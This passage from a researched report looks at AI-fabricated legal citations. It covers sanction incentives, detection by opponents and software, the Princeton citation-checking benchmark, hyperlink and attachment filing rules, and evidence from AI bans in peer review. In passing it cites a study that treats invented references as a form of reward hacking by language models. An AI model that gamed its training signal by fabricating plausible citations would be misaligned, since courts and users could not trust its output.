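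These lawyers are probably unusual. Only five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and the one with four cases in 30 days may have filed all the documents before any judge imposed a penalty. However, her sample ends in October 2025, only weeks after some of the others had their first case. The small number of repeat cases could mean that sanctions deter the lawyers who receive them but do much less to deter others. Embarrassment alone could also explain it.

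### When skipping the check pays

The usual fines may not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer $300 of time and that the penalty for a fabricated citation is $2,500. A lawyer who cares only about money will check only if the chance that skipping the check leads to the penalty is above 12% (300 ÷ 2,500 = 0.12).

The real chance of a fine is likely to be much lower, because the unchecked brief has to contain a fabricated citation, someone has to notice it, and the judge has to impose a fine. Assume that 5% of unchecked AI-assisted briefs contain a fabricated citation, that opponents or judges notice half of those, and that half of the noticed cases end in a fine. The first two figures are guesses. The third is slightly high, because even if every monetary sanction in Langham's 2025 count had fallen on a lawyer, only 47% of the lawyers'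 cases would have ended in one.

Multiplying the three figures gives a 1.25% chance of being fined, about a tenth of the chance needed for the fine to deter. The expected fine is therefore $31. A court would have to raise the fine to $24,000 for checking to be worth $300.

Including harm to reputation changes the result. Suppose a lawyer loses $20,000 in future work whenever a judge publicly describes the fabricated citation, with or without a fine. Ramirez claimed "significant and irreversible harm" to his reputation before he had paid anything.

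| Scenario | Expected loss from not checking | More than the $300 cost of checking? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 fine only | $31 | No |
| Fine doubled to $5,000 | $63 | No |
| $2,500 fine and $20,000 reputational loss | $531 | Yes |
| The same, but only a quarter noticed | $266 | No |
| The same, but all noticed | $1,063 | Yes |

Under these assumptions, publicity matters a great deal and the fine hardly matters. Detection also matters more than the size of the fine, since halving the detection rate is enough to make skipping the check profitable again. A court could prevent more fabricated citations by naming lawyers in published decisions and checking more briefs than by doubling its fines.

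Lowering the cost of checking works just as well. If software cut that cost from $300 to $30, even the $31 expected fine would be just enough to justify checking.

The threat of a penalty does not deter people who do not know they are at risk. A filer who believes that the chatbot is looking up real cases sees no chance of a fabricated citation, so the size of the penalty makes no difference to them. Many self-represented litigants are in this position, as was Ramirez, if he was telling the truth. Fines can help such people only when they hear that someone else was fined.

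Self-represented litigants also have no professional reputation to lose. Liu and colleagues worry that if courts simply keep raising penalties for them, people who face a large fine and have no reliable way to check AI's output may stop using it altogether, even for low-risk tasks. A permissive rule with heavy sanctions would then affect them much as a ban would.

### Who notices fabricated citations

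Opposing parties often find fabricated citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government. They also caught bad citations before AI. Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360 that lawyers had often cited cases to her that did not support their arguments, and that opposing counsel or her law clerks sometimes pointed this out.

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check citations, but some don't. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges, while preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and ten that misrepresented the law. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the other side's lawyer why he had not raised them. A federal court in Delaware also found the false authorities itself, before a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers (Law360's *2 Attys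 Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Part of the reason may be that checking costs money and the opponent rarely gets it back. HoosierVac's opponent asked that Ramirez's penalty cover the time its lawyers had spent responding to his briefs. Dinsmore had to refuse, because a judge who raises a Rule 11 violation without a motion from the other side cannot award fees. The $39,000 order in New York rewarded the lawyers who found the problem. If such orders became normal, more opponents would check citations, but this would not help in cases where the opponent has no lawyer.

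The detection probability is unknown because nobody has counted the fabricated citations that went unnoticed. Ramirez's two earlier briefs had been on the court's file for some time before Dinsmore looked at them, and without the third brief their fabrications might never have been found. One lawyer's briefs cannot show how often this happens, however. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that fabrications are probably far more common than the reported cases, since nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI for legal research. That is likely, but the share of lawyers who use AI does not show how many of them file something false.

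Researchers could estimate how many fabricated citations go undetected by having two people check the same filings separately, a method biologists use to count animals they can't all see. Suppose an opponent finds 40 fabricated citations in a set of briefs and a clerk finds 30, including 12 (40%) that the opponent also found. If the opponent found the same share of all fabricated citations, there were 100 in total, and the two missed 42. The estimate would be too low if both tended to find the same obvious fakes, which seems likely.

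### How well software finds them

A court that checked every citation automatically would depend much less on opposing lawyers to find errors. Liu and colleagues at Princeton built the most thorough test of whether software can do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that AI models had made about real cases, and most of these statements were wrong. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contained one of five types of error, ranging from non-existent cases to misrepresented content.

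The researchers tested five models on 390 of these 1,300 excerpts. Each model worked as an agent, with up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, open opinions, and keep notes on what it had confirmed. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, running the Opus 4.8 model.

They report three measures. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

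F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (precision), giving it an F1 of 55.0%. Claude Code found fewer errors, with 62.8% recall, but its precision was 76.1% and it had the best F1, at 68.8%.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
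| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Incorrect page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Both did well on invented cases, which have caused most of the trouble. These were also the easiest to find, because the researchers cited law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot tends to cite a real series with a believable page number. Recall on invented cases may therefore be lower in real filings. The short excerpts also made the task easier. They typically contained two citations, and GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of them, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

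The researchers attribute the poor results on page numbers mainly to missing information, since a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that models also miss wrong page citations when they have the text. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the argument. When he had swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When he had changed only the page within the right case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

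The models tended to accept a page if it was on the right topic. Telling them to check the page itself helped, but also made them reject more valid citations. GPT-4o, which caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, also flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4%, but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages. Both studies used models from before mid-2026, and the best current models would probably do better.

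Checking has also become very cheap. Demir's test of matching cited cases to their holdings also included "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The best of them was right 88.1% of the time, about the same as the best text-writing model, at about 1/55 of the cost. The text-writing model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. However, the models chose from a short list of answers, which is easier than checking a real brief.

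### False alarms when fabrications are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test contained an error. Of every 100 flags GPT-5 raised, 41 were right and 59 were wrong. Errors are presumably far rarer in real filings, so a larger share of a checker's flags would be wrong. If one citation in 100 contained an error, GPT-5 would find about one twenty-fifth as many errors in the same amount of text and raise at least as many false alarms. It would then raise fewer than two correct flags for every 59 false ones, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong.

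A court that wanted to catch only invented cases could use a simpler check of whether each cited case exists. The main source of false alarms would then be real cases missing from the database. About 10% of the citations in the Princeton briefs were not in CourtListener, often because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A basic program would flag them all, while a good agent would search elsewhere before deciding. The table applies the Princeton error rates to 1,000 citations, assuming 10 are invented and 990 are real.

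| Checker | Invented cases found, out of 10 | Real but missing cases wrongly flagged | Share of these flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic lookup | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 67 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 25 | 28% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 9 | 11 | 46% |

These shares are upper limits, because the checkers would also flag some real cases that are in the database. The basic lookup row assumes that the program compares names as well as numbers, since an invented case may have the number of a real one.

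Even a checker whose flags are usually wrong could save a court a lot of work. If looking up a citation takes five minutes, checking all 1,000 by hand would take 83 hours, while checking only GPT-5's 35 flags would take about three hours. The danger is in treating a flag as proof. A judge who ordered a lawyer to explain every flagged case would accuse honest lawyers more often than careless ones, and a self-represented litigant might not know how to show that an obscure case is real.

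One way to reduce that risk is to let the software label a citation "unverifiable", rather than only real or fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of how training affects invented references, uses this label for legal citations that CourtListener cannot match. A court could do the same and ask the filer for a copy of any case labeled this way.

Lawyers can already buy similar checks to run before they file. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a product that checks citations against several commercial databases, verifies quotations, and keeps a record that a partner in the firm can inspect. Users have to upload a copy of any case that only Westlaw holds.

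### Checking citations when people file them

Courts could also refuse to accept a document until its citations pass a test. In their Princeton blog post, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing, much as a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County screens default judgment requests for defects. Two other proposals would have the filer, rather than the court, do the checking.

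The first is a hyperlink rule, which the lawyer Oliver Roberts set out in the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Every citation in an electronic filing would need a working link to the authority on an official website or in a reputable database. A lawyer who tried to link to an invented case would find no page for it, and so would discover the problem before the judge did. Roberts argues that this makes lawyers check at the right moment, whereas with a certificate they only promise that they have checked.

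eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) reports an objection from Tyler Maulsby, a specialist in legal ethics, that AI can invent a web address as easily as a case. Software could catch an address that leads nowhere, but a working link may lead to a different case. The court would have to compare the name and number in the brief with those on the linked page, which is difficult if the page is behind a paywall. The same article notes that most of the leading legal AI tools already provide links, and that lawyers have filed false citations anyway.

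A bigger weakness is that Roberts's model rule exempts self-represented litigants unless a judge orders otherwise, so it would not address most of the problem even if it worked perfectly on lawyers. It also excuses anyone who certifies in good faith that their office technology makes linking too burdensome. Feldman, who told MacMull he had given up his research subscription because of the cost, might well have claimed that exception.

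The other proposal, by Ryan Walter in the National Law Review in June 2026, would require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the attached files and reject the brief if any file was missing. Walter believes a fabricated citation "could never pass" because it has no text to attach.

The lawyers in *Mata* filed copies or excerpts of opinions that ChatGPT had written, and a system that checked only whether a file was attached would have accepted them. To catch such fakes, the court would have to compare each attachment with an authentic copy, and if it could find one, it would hardly need the attachment. Requiring lawyers to attach the cases they cite would still make it harder to file a fake case by accident, since most people who looked for the text would realise that it did not exist.

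Neither proposal stops a brief from misrepresenting a real case, because the case still has a working link and a genuine text. Roberts accepts this limit, and Walter says only that his plan would not solve every problem. Attached copies would still make some of these errors easier to find, because software could search them for each quotation in the brief and an opponent could open the right page without paying for a database.

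Linking to each cited case or attaching a copy adds little work for a lawyer who already reads every case. The appellate briefs that Liu and colleagues collected averaged about 87 citations. At one minute each, adding links would take roughly an hour and a half, and a lawyer who saved each case during research could attach the copies in less time. A filer without a subscription would have more trouble, since about one citation in ten might not be available on the main free site. That person could cite only freely available cases, but might have to leave out the best authority.

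Courts have not yet properly tested either idea. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports that no one had formally implemented Roberts's proposal. eDiscovery Today says several judges planned to watch how the Illinois courts implemented such a rule, but no results from Illinois seem to have appeared. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allows links to authorities but does not require them (*Hyperlinks in Electronically Filed Documents*).

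New York comes closest to offering a test of whether requiring links to legal authorities reduces fabricated citations. Since 2020, an order for the Commercial Division of its state trial court has required links to other documents in the same case and has let judges require links to legal authorities as well. If some judges have required those additional links and others have not, their cases could be compared within one court, but nobody appears to have done so.

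## When bans on AI use have held in other professional settings

So few judges have banned AI drafting that court records can't show whether a ban can work. Scientific conferences and journals have restricted AI too, and some have measured whether people obeyed. The best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. Like lawyers, reviewers write reasoned arguments under time pressure, and the people who make the rules mostly can't see them do it.

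### A ban on AI in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) barred reviewers from using language models in 2025, and offered two policies for 2026. The conservative policy prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own papers rejected.

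The conference carried out that threat. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers used a language model in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with the 398 of them who were reviewing in return for having a paper of their own considered. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool. The organisers used an automated test and had a person check every review it flagged. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, but the test caught only the most careless copying from a chatbot.

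Those 795 reviews were 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, estimated actual AI use in two other ways, and both gave much higher figures. In an anonymous survey that left out the reviewers already caught, 165 of 732 respondents under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classed only about half of the sampled reviews written under the ban as human-written.

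About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If the survey is right, nearly 2,900 of them broke it and the conference caught about one in six of those. If the detector is right, the conference caught about 3% of the reviews that broke the rule. An estimate based only on the enforcement record would have put compliance at 98.5%. This is a good reason to distrust lists of caught lawyers as a measure of how many lawyers obey.

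In the study's randomised trial, the conference assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them had said they would accept either. Pangram detected signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the permissive policy, so the ban cut the share by about a fifth. Detectors make mistakes, but Pangram should make similar ones in both groups, so the difference is more trustworthy than either percentage.

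The ban's true effect on AI use may have been larger, because Pangram cannot detect when a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a theorem but writes the review alone. In the survey, 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reported using a language model, about four times the share under the ban. But those groups were not random, and people who had promised not to use AI had a reason to deny using it, even anonymously.

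The ban had almost no effect on the conference's decisions or on reviewers' scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. A court would want to know whether less AI use led to fewer errors, but the trial can't show this because Kim and colleagues did not count false statements in the reviews.

### Choosing a ban and having one imposed

Before the conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. In the second survey, which had 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) predicted that enforcement would be less adversarial if most people under the ban had opted into it.

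Kim and colleagues' detector results show how much AI use varied with what reviewers wanted:

| Policy the reviewer wanted | Policy the reviewer got | Reviews classed as human-written (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59.0% (52.8–65.2%) |
| Either | Ban | 47.4% (41.2–53.7%) |
| Either | Permissive | 37.0% (27.6–46.4%) |
| Permissive | Permissive | 29.0% (20.1–37.9%) |

Compliance was about 12 percentage points higher among reviewers who chose the ban than among those who only accepted it. This does not show that choosing the ban improved compliance, because people who ask for a ban probably dislike AI and would have used it less anyway. Some also had a practical reason to choose it, since authors who wanted their own papers reviewed without AI had to be willing to review without it.

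The table has no row for reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy but were put under the ban. The conference had reserved the right to do this, but Agarwal and colleagues confirm that it never did. If the ban had changed the behaviour of reviewers with this preference as much as it did in the randomised trial, about 42% of their reviews would have looked human-written. The figure could easily be lower, since these reviewers most wanted to use AI. A judge's ban, by contrast, applies to every lawyer in the case, including those keenest to use AI.

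The closest example of a ban imposed on everyone is from the American Association for Cancer Research, which prohibited AI in peer review for its journals in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 29,544 sets of reviewer comments from ten of those journals. Detections fell in the quarter when the ban began, then started rising again as they had before, reaching 4.8% of reviewer comments in 2024.

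Evanko and Di Natale conclude that such policies can have a limited impact. Their data are consistent with that but don't prove it, because every journal in the study had the ban on reviewers' AI use and nobody knows how fast that use would have grown without it. In 2024 the detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts, where authors could use AI if they disclosed it. The rate among reviewers was much lower, perhaps partly because of the ban, or perhaps because reviewers had less use for AI.

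### Journal rules on declaring AI use

Journals require authors to declare AI use more often than they forbid it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers from patterns in the wording. Of the journals, 3,556 required a declaration, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, and only 27 banned AI writing. AI use grew at the same pace in journals with and without a policy.

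He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, declared AI help with writing. They estimated that AI use in early 2025 was roughly 40 times declared use, though this ratio is imprecise because it divides a share of AI-written content by a share of papers. The stronger evidence against the policies is that about 70% of all the journals had an AI policy, but those journals published only two-thirds of the papers with a declaration. The policies therefore do not seem to have produced any extra declarations. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

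How a journal asks about AI use may affect how often authors declare it. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, asks everyone who submits a manuscript about their use of AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Real use was probably much higher, but JAMA Network authors still declared AI use far more often than the authors He and Bu studied or litigants in Canada's Federal Court.

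Declaration rates also vary widely between publishers in the same field. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations of AI use in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society. It is unlikely that engineers who publish with Elsevier use AI several times as often as those who publish with Wiley, so the difference probably comes from how each publisher asks for declarations.

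Authors may leave most AI use undeclared even when disclosure is mandatory. The cancer research association required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a paper, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. That percentage is presumably of authors whose text the detector had flagged, since 25% of all authors would have been close to full compliance.

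Statements about AI use are common at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found them in 40% of the papers accepted by one 2025 conference and 64% of the papers submitted to another, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR rejects papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it. That threat may explain part of the difference from journals, but computer scientists are also unusually relaxed about AI, and in some of the statements the authors report using none.

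Most of these statements covered the use of AI to polish text or edit code. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, researchers considered these two uses less in need of disclosure.

### Conditions for a ban that works

None of these restrictions held completely, and their failures suggest that people must be able to recognise what a ban covers while they are working. A narrow rule is not always clearer than a broad one. ICML's total ban was broad and simple, whereas its permissive policy let reviewers ask a chatbot to explain a passage but not to summarise the paper. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted a use it expressly forbade, compared with the 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban. The permissive group was keener on AI to begin with, but reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often said they had been unsure what was allowed. The policy also did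 not cover another common use, asking a model to check a paper's technical correctness.

An unclear boundary also makes it harder to punish anyone fairly. NeurIPS (2026), another machine learning conference, required papers in its track for opinion pieces to be substantially written by humans, with AI used only for copy-editing or similar changes. It rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), mostly because of high scores from Pangram, and demanded proof of compliance for another 123. The proof had to include earlier versions of the paper and show that AI had not added any ideas. The chairs conceded that the terms of their rule were "inherently ambiguous".

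A ban is also weak if nobody can tell when people break it. Evanko and Di Natale ran their detector on several years of stored reviews, so a reviewer for the cancer journals in 2023 probably had little reason to expect a check. Detections fell briefly, as they would if reviewers first took the ban seriously and then realised that nobody was checking. But growing use of AI everywhere could have produced the same pattern.

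There is less evidence on penalties. IOP Publishing, which owns physics journals, forbids AI in peer review but responds mildly when it suspects a breach. It contacts the reviewer and may withdraw the report, according to Research Information's *Navigating the future of peer review in the age of generative AI*. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports that a third of the researchers in an IOP survey said they used AI to support their reviewing. But only 348 of the 30,570 people invited replied, and those who used AI may have done so when reviewing for other publishers.

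ICML's penalty was severe, since a rejected paper can set a researcher back months, yet thousands of reviewers apparently took the risk, perhaps because they were unlikely to be caught. The conference could test whether the penalty deterred anyone by comparing reviewers who had a paper at stake with those who did not. It caught 398 of the first group and 108 of the second, but neither its statement nor Kim and colleagues' study gives the size of each group under the ban.

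Telling people about the rule clearly helps. ICML displayed each reviewer's policy on the review website and repeated it beside every paper. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a language model, 61.7% cited the policy. This is good evidence that many professionals will obey a ban they know about, even when they could easily break it undetected. By contrast, most of the journals He and Bu studied stated their rule on declaring AI use only in guidance for authors, and very few authors followed it.

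People also need another way to get the work done. Reviewers who had used AI in ways they thought doubtful often blamed a heavy workload. In the organisers' earlier surveys, about 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them. In the cancer journals, authors outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to use AI, so a ban on writing help burdens them more. Even an approved substitute can fail if people like it less. Kim and colleagues cite a workplace study in which staff preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had sanctioned. They also cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which roughly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy. That figure covers rules of every kind, so it can't show whether outright bans do worse than looser rules.

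### Witness statements and legal research

These conditions give very different results for two bans a court might adopt. One, already in force in New South Wales, forbids using AI to write the content of witness evidence. The other would forbid lawyers and litigants from using AI to find cases.

| Condition | Ban for witness statements | Ban for legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | Mostly | No |
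| Visible breaches | Partly | Rarely |
| Likely penalty | Unknown, but severe if proved | Unlikely without an admission |
| People know the rule | Yes, if the form states it | Lawyers perhaps, others seldom |
| Workable alternative | Yes | Good for some lawyers, poor for many litigants |

The rule that a witness's words must be their own is fairly easy to explain, although the boundary blurs when AI helps with preparation. Opponents have some chance of exposing a breach because they can question the witness in court about an unfamiliar phrase or how the statement was written. New South Wales also requires every affidavit to include a statement about AI, which shows the rule to the person swearing it. Lawyers can still ask the witness what happened and write down the answer, as they ordinarily did before chatbots.

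A ban on using AI for legal research has no workable boundary because search engines and legal databases now contain AI. Violations are also nearly impossible to detect. A detector can look for signs of AI in a paragraph, but a list of five real cases looks the same whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. A nonexistent case strongly suggests that someone used AI, but by then the court can punish the false citation itself. A lawyer with a good database could manage without a chatbot, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know another way to find relevant cases.

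The ban most likely to hold would therefore do less to reduce fabricated citations, because witnesses rarely cite cases. A ban on using AI for legal research would target the right activity, but its effect would depend on who obeyed it. Suppose lawyers use AI research for 100 briefs and three contain a fabricated citation. A ban as effective as ICML's appeared to be in the randomised trial would stop AI use in about 20 of them. If those 20 were typical, the expected number of briefs with fabrications would fall from 3 to 2.4. If the lawyers who obeyed were more careful, and only 1% of their briefs would have contained a fabrication, it would fall only to 2.8.

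There is a little evidence that careful reviewers are more likely to obey a ban. ICML gave its best reviewers gold awards, and they were overrepresented in the survey. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the share who admitted breaking the ban rose slightly, from 22.5% to 23.3%, which suggests that gold reviewers had broken it less often. Gold reviewers who used AI were also more likely to say they had checked its output extremely carefully.

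### What a court can check that a conference cannot

A ban on AI use could hold better in peer review than in litigation because reviewers depend on the same few conferences for years, whereas a self-represented litigant may deal with a court only once. It could also hold less well, because a litigant faces an opponent who gains from finding mistakes. In most reviews, only the paper's authors have that incentive, and they can't see how the reviewer worked.

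The most important difference is that ICML and NeurIPS had to determine how a text was written, while a court only has to find out whether a case exists. Scientific conferences can check references in the same way. In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs a leading conference on language technology, found non-existent references in over 100 papers it had already accepted and rejected all of those papers. Software flagged suspect references, and experts confirmed that the works did not exist. The organisers applied the rule to false references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so no author had to produce old drafts to prove their innocence.

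The rule had not stopped those authors from citing nonexistent works, and their papers had passed peer review, but it let the conference catch them before publication without guessing whether they had used AI. EACL, the association's European conference, is having software check the references in every paper submitted for 2027, whether or not a reviewer has questioned them.
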